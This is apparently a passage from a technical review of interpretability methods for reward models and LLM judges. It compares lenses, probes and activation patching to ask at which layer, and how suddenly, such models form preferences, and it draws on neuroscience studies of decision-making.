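Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on features the network itself uses. They searched for the directions in the state that most affected the lens, erased each one by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the network's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the network (a rank correlation of 0.89), and none mattered to the lens alone. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text and checked whether the lens and the output changed in the same way.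 The two agreed better at later layers, so the result is much less reassuring for early layers, where a misleading correlation would do the most harm.

In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a map trained to match the final output may hide the steps in between. They describe a newer method, the Jacobian lens, that measures how small changes in an intermediate state affect the final state, averaged over many texts. For a scalar head, the same method would read each layer along the average gradient of the score. In the four-layer network, this gives the correct margin of 3 after layer 2. In the length example, it gives length no weight, because changing the length information alone doesn't change the score. But an average gradient describes only small changes, and in language models the method gives noisy results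 at early layers.

### Probing for the human label

A probe uses the same states but a different target. In a scalar reward model, a linear probe at layer ℓ would estimate the probability that people prefer response A as

P(A is better) = σ(u(ℓ)·(h_A(ℓ) − h_B(ℓ)))

The probe's weights u(ℓ) come from logistic regression on human labels, without using the model's own score. So the probe shows whether a layer contains information about which response is better, even if the model gives the worse response a higher final score.

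The egg problem shows why this is useful. Suppose a reward model scores the four paragraphs that end in "eight" above the correct "Nine." A good tuned readout should end up ranking the four paragraphs higher too, because it predicts the model's score. But a probe at layer 20 might rank "Nine." higher. That would mean the model had information pointing to the right answer but its score did not reflect it, which is a different fault from being unable to do the arithmetic.

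Mukherjee and Sitaram found a gap of this kind in LLM judges. They tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface. The verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6 percent of the time, while probes on the same judges' activations reached 84.6 percent. But the probes could have learned to pick the shorter answer, which alone gets 79.9 percent on this benchmark. When they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features and fitted the probes again, accuracy fell to 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations seem to contain some information about quality beyond those nine features, though much less than 84.6 percent suggests.

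Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked at scalar reward models, where the rank correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher for a reading from a middle layer than for the final score. This suggests that the head can receive information about quality and then lose it.

A probe cannot show that the model uses what it finds. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may ignore the information altogether, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can even compute the answer itself from unrelated features. They recommend simple probes and a comparison with random labels. One can also project the probe's direction out of the state,

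h′ = h − (u·h / |u|²) u

and see whether the output changes. If it does, the network depended on something along that direction. If it doesn't, the network may still have used the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### Changing the activations

Activation patching tests the network directly by changing part of its computation. Researchers run the reward model on both responses and save the activations. They then run it again on response A, replace a chosen activation with the one saved from response B, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The effect of the patch is the drop in A's score. Dividing that drop by the original margin, A's lead over B, gives 1 if the patch removes the whole lead.

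Nadaf's library offers three ways to replace activations. Putting activations from the worse response into the better one tests whether a component is necessary for the high score. Doing the reverse tests whether the component is sufficient to raise the low score. Replacing activations with zeros doesn't require a second response, but such states never occur in normal use, so the result may be meaningless. The other two methods can also create unnatural combinations of activations, though usually less extreme ones.

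The choice of position is just as important. Replacing the residual stream at every token after layer 1 would turn A's run into B's, so the preference would always appear to form at the beginning. Learning about depth requires patching something smaller, such as the state at the last token. Patching that state after layer 1 of the growing network, or after layer 2 of the rotating network, makes A's final score equal to B's and reduces the margin to zero. In both networks, patching locates the preference at the layer that determines it, while the reward lens locates it much later.

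An LLM judge can compare both responses in a single run, so a patch from another run can reverse its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram define the causal decision depth as the earliest point, as a fraction of the network's depth, at which patching the residual stream reliably flips the output. In most of the LLM judges they studied, this point comes well before the depth at which a lens can read the verdict, as in the rotating network. They caution that the causal decision depth marks only where a patch first carries enough information to change the outcome. The decision may still form gradually over several layers.

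Patching is slow. On one A100 processor, patching all 64 attention and MLP parts takes about half an hour, while Nadaf's reward lens takes about five seconds per pair. Nadaf's library also handles patching between responses of different lengths poorly. It copies activations token by token up to the length of the shorter response, so it often pairs unrelated words. When the response receiving the patch is the longer one, its last token, which matters most, keeps its own activations.

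This could explain why, in one Skywork pair, patching the last layer's MLP had almost no effect even though that MLP contributed 5.60 points to the margin. Nadaf attributes such mismatches to redundancy, but that can't explain this one, because no attention or MLP part runs after the last MLP to compensate for the change. Replacing the MLP's output at the last token should change the score by roughly its contribution, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. But if the better response was the longer one, the patch never reached the last token, so the effect had to be zero. Patching only the last token of each response would avoid the problem, because those two tokens correspond to each other however long the responses are.

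## At which layer does a reward model form its preference?

In Skywork, the open reward model with 32 layers, the reward margin reaches half its final value at about layer 29. Experiments that replace activations (patching) point to much earlier layers, either the first or middle ones in two reward models and those slightly past the middle in LLM judges. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, and some probably comes from flaws in the patching.

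The figure for Skywork comes from Nadaf, who applied the reward lens to Skywork and ArmoRM, both with 32 layers and about eight billion parameters. The preference pairs came from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models: 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the average crystallisation depth with its standard deviation, and the average size of the final margin in each model's own units:

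| Category | Skywork depth | Skywork margin | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

Skywork's average depth barely differs between categories, which Nadaf takes as a sign that a single mechanism assembles every preference near the output. But depths would also be uniform if the later layers enlarged the whole state, because the depths would then depend only on the rate of growth. A minority of pairs get halfway much earlier than the average of 0.90, since the standard deviation is 0.13 and no depth can exceed 1.

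ArmoRM's averages are much harder to interpret. Its depths for correctness vary more than depths picked at random between 0 and 1, which would have a standard deviation of 0.29. Nadaf attributes the spread to ArmoRM's mixture of 19 scores. Small margins could also cause it, because a chance fluctuation in an early layer can then take the margin past half its final value. A fluctuation of 0.01 is enough if the final margin is 0.02, but a final margin of 0.10 requires a fluctuation of 0.05. ArmoRM's average depths rise in the same order as its margins, from correctness to safety, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak because four categories would line up this way by chance one time in 24.

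The lens also measures a different quantity from the one ArmoRM outputs. It averages the 19 directions equally, ignoring the gate, the small network that weights the scores for each prompt. Suppose there were only two scores, and response A led response B by 0.4 on correctness but trailed by 0.6 on brevity. Equal weights would give A a margin of −0.1. If the gate put 90 percent of the weight on correctness, the model's actual margin would be +0.3, so the lens would indicate a preference for B when the model prefers A. Nadaf declines to include the gate in a single direction because the weights vary with the input. But they depend only on the prompt, so both responses in a pair share them. One could run the model, record the weights, and build the right direction for each pair.

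Nadaf also compared the shapes of the two models' trajectories, on one pair per category, and found correlations of 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.81 for safety and 0.84 for correctness. These correlations are very weak evidence that the two models form preferences in the same way, because curves that rise from near zero to a final value correlate strongly even when their shapes differ. For example, over 32 layers, a straight line and a curve that grows by 20 percent per layer have a correlation of 0.82, although the line reaches half its final value at a depth of 0.5 and the curve at about 0.9.

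Splitting the score into contributions from each attention and MLP component also suggests that the preference forms near the end of the network. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last MLP is among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models. In Skywork, other MLPs in the last few layers appear almost as regularly. ArmoRM's main contributors are more varied, and for safety the second most frequent is the MLP in layer 13. Any two categories share nine or ten of their ten main contributors in Skywork, but only six to eight in ArmoRM.

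This does not independently confirm the late crystallisation depth, because the lens margin after a given layer is the running total of these same contributions. If late layers contribute most, the margin must rise late. Both results show at which layers the preference appears along the reward direction, but finding which parts of the network produce it requires changing those parts.

### Patching the two reward models

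Nadaf patched all 64 attention and MLP parts of each model, replacing their activations for the better response with those for the worse one. If large contributions meant large causal effects, ranking the parts by contribution and by patching effect would give similar orders. The rank correlations show that they don't:

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
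| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contribute 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points to the margin, but patching them has almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP changes the score by 30.31 points, the second layer's MLP by 11.53, and the first layer's attention by 6.09. On the correctness pair, patching attention in layers 12, 10 and 15 has the largest effects, at 13 to 16 points each. So patching doesn't identify a single region of the network either.

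Each correlation describes a single pair, the first in its category, because patching is slow. Three of the six differ from zero at the 5 percent level, and all three are negative. But that test treats the 64 parts as independent, which they are not, and it doesn't show how other pairs would behave. On the ArmoRM correctness pair, the ordinary correlation is +0.42 and the rank correlation is +0.125, so a few extreme parts can change the result a lot. The data show convincingly that contributions can be a poor guide to causal effects, but not that the relationship is typically negative.

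Every later layer depends on how the first layers process the words, so corrupting the first layers would change the score in almost any network, including one that computed quality only in its last layer. Large effects in the first layers therefore don't show that the preference forms there either.

### When a patch reverses a judge's verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a more targeted experiment on 41 LLM judges. They gave each judge 8 to 12 pairs of answers, showing each pair once in the original order and once swapped. At each of ten depths, they copied the residual stream from the swapped run into the original run, only at the token where the judge gives its verdict, and let the remaining layers run. The causal decision depth is the earliest of the ten at which this copying changed the verdict for more than half the pairs.

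The patch worked at a median depth of 0.58, while the logit lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91. The patch depth was earlier in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The ten-point depth grid is coarse, but the gap is about three steps, so rounding can't explain it. Lucky matches can't explain it either, because they would make the lens depth too early and shrink the gap.

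Patching the state at the last token can reverse the verdict even if that state doesn't yet contain a decision. Suppose that after layer 18 of 32, the state holds separate quality estimates for the two answers, 7 for the first and 4 for the second, and that layer 29 compares them. In the swapped run, the estimates are 4 and 7, so copying that run's layer-18 state into the original run reverses the verdict. A lens would show no verdict before layer 29 because the model hasn't yet compared the estimates. This hypothetical judge would have a patching depth of 0.56 and a lens depth of 0.91, almost exactly the medians in the experiment.

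The comparison could also happen earlier than the patch suggests. A judge might compute which answer is better at tokens before the last, while processing the second answer, and move the result to the last token only at layer 18. The causal decision depth would then mark the layer where the result reaches the last token. So 0.58 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the depth at which judges compare answers.

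This figure is even harder to apply to scalar reward models because, unlike a judge, they process one response at a time, and the margin between the two scores is calculated outside the network. No layer therefore compares the two responses, so "forming a preference" can only mean that the model has computed enough about each response for their scores to differ.

The judge task closest to a reward model's is scoring a single answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that the decision in this task forms at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0. This is very close to the crystallisation depth in Skywork, so the earlier depth reported for judges may be due to their comparing two answers.

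*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers another explanation for late rubric scores. It describes a small set of connections in the middle to late layers that judges use for several evaluation tasks. Setting these connections to zero destroys the judges' ability to evaluate, but in most of the models it harms factual knowledge less than removing the same number of random connections of the same type. Separate parts of the model then turn the evaluation into the required output, such as a rating or a category. A judge's score could therefore appear late because the model still has to put its evaluation into words, which a scalar reward model never does. However, "middle to late" is too broad to conflict with a depth of 0.9.

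Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, also studied judges that scored one text at a time. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and counted the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries experts rated highly or on summaries they rated poorly. For coherence, Gemma 3, which has 62 layers, had no such features at layer 16, 3 at layer 31, 64 at layer 40 and 74 at layer 53. Most of the information about coherence that the method can detect in this model therefore appears between layers 31 and 40, about half to two-thirds of the way through.

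In Qwen 3.5, the other judge, the number of features dipped at layer 40 for every criterion, so the pattern may not be general. The published descriptions of Gemma's features also mention numbers and code, not summaries, so the features may correlate with quality in this dataset without representing it.

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) found that preference tuning had its strongest effect at a middle layer of an ordinary language model, but tested only one small model on 80 pairs.

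### Results from other scalar reward models

Mukherjee and Sitaram also examined nine scalar reward models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Skywork and ArmoRM, and changed activations in five of them. The rank correlation between contributions and causal effects was 0.32, almost the same as the 0.31 they found in judges. An earlier calculation for reward models had given about 0.97, but a control with random components showed that this was an artefact. The 0.32 figure is probably a better estimate than Nadaf's negative averages, which rest on a single pair per category. Both studies support not inferring a component's causal importance from its contribution.

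As mentioned earlier, middle layers matched human labels better than the final scores did. The best middle layer had a rank correlation of 0.355 with the labels, compared with 0.055 for the final scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude from this gap that reward models, too, form the reward in the middle of the network.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A middle layer can track human labels better than the final score does, but this doesn't show that the final score comes from that layer. The low figure of 0.055 is evidence against this, because it means the final scores barely reflect the labels that the middle layer tracks. Choosing the best layer after trying them all also makes the middle layer look somewhat better than it is. Mukherjee and Sitaram report no causal decision depth for the reward models.

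### Information that is decodable, influential or used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse. Information is decodable if someone can predict it from the activations. It has causal influence if changing it changes the output. The model uses it if the information helps produce the output in a run without intervention.

In the egg problem, a probe that picks "Nine." shows only that the information is decodable. If adding a vector along the probe's direction raises the score of "Nine.", the information can also influence the score. But the model may not use it when scoring real answers. The added vector may be much larger than any that occurs naturally, and may activate a part of the network that is normally inactive.

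Probes, the tuned readout, and Haldar and colleagues' feature counts provide evidence only of decodability. Patching and steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) provide evidence of influence. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim to have shown decodability and influence in judges, but not use. The two also varied almost independently across the 39 judges. The causal decision depth (how early a patch can reverse a judge's verdict) had a correlation of only 0.06 with how much a probe improved on the verdict, so it is almost no help in predicting how much information about quality the verdict leaves out.

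The reward lens doesn't fit neatly into these categories. After the last layer, the margin along the reward direction determines the output, so the model uses that information. The same projection can be calculated at layer 15, but this doesn't show that the model uses it, because later layers may add to it, cancel it or respond to something else.

### Why the methods disagree

Indirect effects explain much of the mismatch between contributions and patching. In the earlier example, a calculation error is stored at right angles to the reward direction. If the MLP in layer 5 stores it and the MLP in layer 30 turns it into a margin of 3 points, the first MLP contributes 0 and the second contributes 3. Patching either MLP removes the whole margin, so each has a patching effect of 3. These effects add up to twice the margin because patching counts the full margin at every necessary step, rather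 than only at the last step as contributions do.

Measurements on judges support this explanation. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 82 percent of the effects behind the judges' biases passed through later parts of the network instead of going straight to the output. Causal effects peaked at layer 18 and contributions at layer 30.

Indirect effects can't explain why patching Skywork's last MLPs has almost no effect, since the layer-30 MLP in the example has a large effect under both methods. As explained earlier, redundancy can't explain the result for the very last MLP either. The patches may have missed the last token. Nadaf's redundancy explanation remains plausible for parts in the middle of a network. Patching several of these parts together would test it, because the combined effect of redundant parts should be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

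The gap between patching and the lens needs a different explanation, because Mukherjee and Sitaram measured both at the same token. They suggest that a middle layer can hold the decisive information in a form that later layers can use but a linear readout can't yet recover.

If the verdict were just stored in a different direction, though, a tuned lens should find it at an earlier layer than the logit lens does. The two lenses find it at the same depth on easy comparisons, so such a rotation is unlikely in judges for those comparisons. The information could be stored nonlinearly, or the judge could have the information it needs for a verdict but not yet have computed one. A tuned lens could also miss a verdict because it is trained to predict text in general, and very little of that text consists of verdicts. In scalar reward models, rotation remains a serious possibility until someone fits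 a tuned readout.

Patches can also create activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how with simple geometry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural states in real networks.

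Some unnatural states are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others are misleading, as Grant and colleagues show with a small invented circuit that has three hidden units and separates class A from class B. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. An intervention meant to turn a B into an A adds the average difference between the classes. For one of the two B inputs, this produces the output for A, but only by activating the third unit. A researcher would conclude that the intervention had revealed how the circuit recognises A, when it had activated a pathway that natural inputs never use.

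Nadaf's largest effects suggest that something similar happened in Skywork. If a patch only replaced evidence about the better response with evidence about the worse one, the score should fall by roughly the margin at most. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points on the helpfulness pair, where the average margin is 6.4. The largest effect on the correctness pair was 15.75 points, where the average margin is 4.5. Unless these two pairs had exceptionally large margins, the patches did more than swap one response's qualities for the other's. A likely reason is that they combined one word's embedding with the first MLP's output for a different word, a mixture that no real text produces.

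This problem is probably less severe in the experiment on judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram copied the whole state at one token, so the vector came from a real run and only its combination with the surrounding tokens was unnatural. Their effects are therefore easier to trust than the ones Nadaf found in early layers.

Nadaf's library includes a check for unnatural activations, but Nadaf reports no results from it, and its default setting looks unsuitable. The check measures how far an activation lies from the average, in standard deviations adjusted for correlations between entries, and flags any distance above 2. That threshold is reasonable for a single number, but an ordinary activation with 4,096 entries lies about √4,096 = 64 from the average, so the check would flag nearly everything. It would then label as misleading nearly every patch that changes the score by at least a tenth of the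 margin, including genuine ones. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful unnatural activations from harmless ones.

### What can be said about the layer of decision

The evidence indicates that, on most pairs, at least half of Skywork's score margin along the reward direction appears only in the last few layers. It doesn't show that those layers determine which response is better. They might evaluate the responses, convert an evaluation that earlier layers had finished into a score, or partly just enlarge a margin that already existed. For ArmoRM, even the claim about where the score margin appears is unreliable, because the head is averaged and the margins are tiny.

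Repeating the judge experiment on a scalar reward model would narrow this down. This would mean running the model on both responses, copying the last token's state from one run to the other after each layer in turn, and recording how much of the margin disappears. If half of it disappeared at layer 18, but the lens showed half the margin only at layer 29, the relevant information would have reached the last token 11 layers before it became a score. If both happened at layer 29, the late reading would be correct for that token. The experiment requires at most 32 extra runs per pair, half as many as patching every attention and MLP part.

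Even then, the answer would apply only to the last token. The model could have detected a wrong sum at an earlier token in layer 8, even though the error could not affect the last token until layer 18 and did not lower the response's score until layer 29. If real reward models work like this, there is no single layer at which they form a preference.

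## Does a model decide gradually or in one step?

Crystallisation depth is the layer at which a margin reaches half its final value, so it doesn't show how suddenly the margin got there. A margin that jumps from zero at layer 29 can have the same depth as one that has been climbing for twenty layers. Most of the evidence on whether models decide gradually or in one step comes from ordinary language models. Neuroscientists have argued over the same question about the brain for more than a decade.

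### Ramps, steps and averages

In a standard experiment, monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots and report its direction by looking to one side. While they decide, many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in planning eye movements, seem to fire at a steadily rising or falling rate. This ramp looks like the running total in the drift-diffusion model. But it appears only in averages over many trials, because one neuron produces too few spikes on a single trial to reveal its firing rate.

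Steps at different times also average into a ramp, and the same thing can happen with layers. Suppose a network with six layers scores five preference pairs, and each margin jumps from 0 to 4 at a single layer:

| After layer | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
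| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The average margin rises by 0.8 per layer, although no single margin rises gradually. The average would be exactly the same if all five margins grew by 0.8 per layer, but the spread would differ. After layer 4, the margins in the table have a standard deviation of about 2, while gradually growing margins would all equal 2.4 and have a standard deviation of 0.

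Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted both kinds of model to the spikes of 40 LIP neurons on single trials. In their ramping model, the firing rate drifts randomly towards a bound. In their stepping model, it jumps once from an undecided level to a high or low one. The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better and matched the variation between trials more closely.

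Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in a *Comment* on that paper, objected that the comparison favoured steps. In the stepping model the jump could occur at any moment, but in the ramping model the ramp had to start at a fixed time. The monkeys watched the dots for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds but probably used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of that time, and a short ramp that starts at a random moment looks a lot like a step. The critics also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each a separate piece of evidence, and the neurons' firing changed by a graded amount after each shape. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016), in their *Response to Comment*, replied that they had claimed only that steps were the better statistical description of most of these spike trains.

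Later work made the two sides look closer. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski et al., 2019) made the ramping model more flexible, and it then accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. However, many of the fitted ramps were so noisy that they were hard to distinguish from jumps.

Recording many neurons at once shows a single decision much more clearly. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 LIP neurons together and combined their activity into one weighted sum, much as a reward head projects the residual stream onto one direction. On single trials, this sum wandered and spread out over time roughly as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

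A gradual process can still end abruptly. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied rats that heard clicks on both sides and had to choose the side with more. At first the clicks drove the neural activity, but the activity then rapidly became mostly independent of them, and clicks after this switch no longer affected the choice. A single model of this process reproduced both neurons whose activity ramped and neurons whose activity stepped, so a step in one component doesn't rule out accumulation in the whole system.

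Researchers who study networks can avoid averaging because a network's activations contain no spiking noise and the reward lens gives the margin of a single pair at every layer. Much of the published evidence on language models still relies on averages, however.

### A fixed layer for multiple-choice answers

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the logit lens to four language models answering multiple-choice questions. They used 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. At each layer, they ranked the option letters by logit, noted the rank of the option the model eventually chose, and averaged this rank over the questions. The hard decision layer is the layer where the average rank improves most.

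Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, had its steepest improvement at layer 25 on all four datasets. On the science questions of QASC, the average rank went from 2.31 after layer 24, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, to 1.04 after layer 25. Mistral's layer of steepest improvement also didn't change between datasets. Llama-3.1-8B improved most steeply at layer 18 of 32 on three datasets and at layer 23 on the fourth, and Granite's steepest layer varied by one across datasets.

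The definition alone doesn't establish a sudden decision, because even a gradual curve has a steepest layer. But the averaging artefact can't explain the Qwen result, because averaging makes steps look gradual, not the reverse. An average rank of 1.04 means that at most 4 of the 100 questions still had a different option on top. One layer earlier, at least 44 did, so the top option must have changed at the same layer for at least 40 questions.

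The evidence for a one-step decision is weaker in Llama. Its average rank on QASC after layer 18 was 1.42, so the model still ranked a different option first for 14 to 42 questions. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the average was 1.97, and a different option still ranked first for at least a third of them. For these questions, the average improves fastest at layer 18, but the model doesn't settle on its answer there.

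Ranks can also create the opposite artefact, making gradual growth look like a jump. Suppose a network's state starts at a wrong answer, at position 0, and moves 0.1 per layer towards the right one, at position 1, and the readout is whichever answer is closer. If the average position is 0.45 after layer 5 and 0.55 after layer 6, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions, the share of questions read as right rises from 16 to 84 percent in one layer, although that layer moved the state no further than any other. A sudden change in rank or accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the underlying quantity.

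The abruptness also depends on how the answer options are labelled. When Aravindan and Kejriwal used Roman numerals, Qwen's steepest layer stayed the same, but its accuracy there was only 57 percent and rose to 77 percent by the final layer. With the letters A to D, accuracy rose from 70 to 72 percent over the same layers. This suggests that the hard decision layer may partly be where a model attaches a label to an option it already favours, a step that a scalar reward model doesn't have.

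### Answers that become readable in one layer

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, avoided option labels by asking four models 2,256 open factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. There were 62 possible answers, so many questions had the same answer. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the last-token states of the questions to which the model gave that answer to get an answer centroid. Rana then counted how often the state of a new question, about a different subject, was closest to the centroid of its own answer.

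In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32 percent after layer 14 to 71 percent after layer 15, and later peaked at 94 percent. The other three models had similar jumps:

| Model | Layers | Layer of the jump | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 32% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 28% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 35% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 35% | 74% |

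Picking the nearest centroid also applies a threshold, so the jump could be the same artefact as in the previous example. Rana's second measure, tightness, is much more informative because it varies continuously. It is the spread between the centroids divided by the scatter of questions around their own centroid. Tightness increases 16- to 25-fold across the network. On a logarithmic scale, the two layer steps at the jump account for 16 to 32 percent of that increase, compared with 5 to 13 percent if every layer contributed equally. So the burst at the jump is real, but most of the increase happens in other layers, and tightness keeps rising for about ten layers after the jump.

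Rana also tested whether the models use the centroids. For questions that a model answered wrongly, Rana shifted the state from the centroid of the given answer towards that of the right one:

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

At 90 percent of the network's depth, this shift produced the right answer for 83 to 97 percent of the questions, while random shifts of the same length did so for only 2 to 4 percent. At layers before the jump, it corrected at most 1 percent of them. The size of the shift doesn't explain this difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, a shift of 17 percent of the state's length corrected 36 percent of the wrong answers at the layer of the jump, but even a shift of 44 percent corrected no more than 4 percent at earlier layers.

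These interventions show convincingly that something changes at the jump, but that change may not be a decision. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last token only at the layer where the jump occurs, and overwrites anything added there earlier. If so, the model could have worked out the answer gradually at earlier tokens. The intervention also becomes steadily more effective after the jump, which a single moment of commitment wouldn't explain.

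Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and the jump came at layer 15 for open questions and usually at layer 18 for multiple choice. The layer of the jump therefore seems to depend on the kind of answer as well as the model. The kind of answer also affects the size of the jump, which was 41 to 52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages but only 7 to 19 for sports.

Networks trained to classify behave differently. Rana cites He and Su, who found that each layer in these networks improves the separation between classes by a roughly constant factor. For a 20-fold improvement over 32 layers, each layer would improve separation by about 10 percent, with no jump. A reward model falls between the two cases because its preference training resembles classification.

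### A tempting answer ahead of the right one

People asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked for a similar conflict inside 18 language models. At each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate the difference in log probability between the right answer and the tempting wrong one. This difference is the closest thing a language model has to a reward margin.

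They summarised each sequence of leads with two measures. "Change of mind" captures how far the model retreats from its strongest preference for the tempting answer. It is zero if the right answer never falls behind, and otherwise

change of mind = min(0, final lead) − lowest lead

"Time to decision" is the earliest layer from which the right answer stays level or ahead. It equals the number of layers if that never happens. For example, if the leads over five layers are −0.5, −2.0, −1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, the change of mind is 2.0 and the time to decision is 4. If the last two leads were −0.8 and −0.6 instead, the change of mind would be 1.4 and the time to decision 5.

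Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer than for questions without one, except for change of mind on syllogisms and on a task about gender stereotypes. Change of mind was highest in medium-sized models. On questions about capitals, the small GPT-2 tended to favour the tempting city throughout, while the very large Llama-3.1 405B tended to favour the right one. OLMo-2 13B started with the tempting city and then switched to the right one.

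The early preference may reflect how common the words are rather than a conflict between intuition and knowledge. In the questions about capitals, the tempting answer was always the most populous city, whose name is likely to be a more common word. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens and found that early layers favour common words whatever the question. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer, but about a third of the final ones. Later layers replaced around 80 percent of those early predictions.

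Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess, then refine", but the early guesses could come from the tuned lens rather than the network. When a state contains little useful information, the lens does best by predicting common words. Hu and colleagues got similar results with the tuned lens and the logit lens, but that doesn't rule out this explanation if both lenses favour common words.

The evidence for two stages in multiple-choice questions is stronger because it includes an intervention. Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options become the top predictions within the first half of the network, and the later layers choose among them. They then copied the last-token state from a question about sentiment, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a question with options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four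 letters. When they copied it at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", because the state by then already determined which kind of answer the model would give.

### Predicting how long people take

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the path through the layers predicts human behaviour better than the final output alone. Their human data included accuracy and response times, and for some tasks typing corrections or mouse movements. Their baseline regression used four properties of the model's final output: its uncertainty, the rank and log probability of the right answer, and the right answer's lead over the wrong one. They then added one measure of the layer dynamics at a time, such as change of mind, and used a Bayes factor to compare how well the regressions with and without it explained the data.

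Many of the added measures improved the prediction, including when the baseline used the middle layer instead of the last. But many combinations of model, task and measure explained almost nothing, and larger models weren't consistently better at predicting people.

This is a reason to take layer trajectories seriously as a source of information about difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence that the model accumulates evidence as people do. If Chicago's fame slows people down and also makes "Chicago" a likely early prediction, change of mind will predict people's response times even if the two processes have nothing else in common.

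### Do harder questions take more layers?

Accumulation models predict slower decisions when the evidence is weaker. Neural recordings show the same effect. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) found that activity in monkeys' brains was pushed more strongly towards the correct choice when the stimulus was easy. The corresponding prediction for a network is that a difficult comparison needs more layers to reach a given margin.

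Crystallisation depth can't test this prediction well because it measures each margin against its own final value. If two margins grow evenly over 32 layers, one by 0.3 per layer and the other by 0.15, both reach half their final value at layer 16. But the first reaches a fixed threshold of 3 at layer 10, and the second reaches it at layer 20. Similar crystallisation depths for easy and hard pairs are therefore compatible with accumulation.

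Studies disagree about whether language models use more of their depth on harder problems. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that the depth used didn't increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. It measured how much skipping each layer changes what later layers compute for later tokens, then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its layer's effect.

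Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, found some effect of difficulty in a more controlled task. Their models read short stories about families and had to name the relationship between two people, always in a single token, by combining a chain of 2 to 10 stated relationships. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Patching also indicated that models generally use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer.

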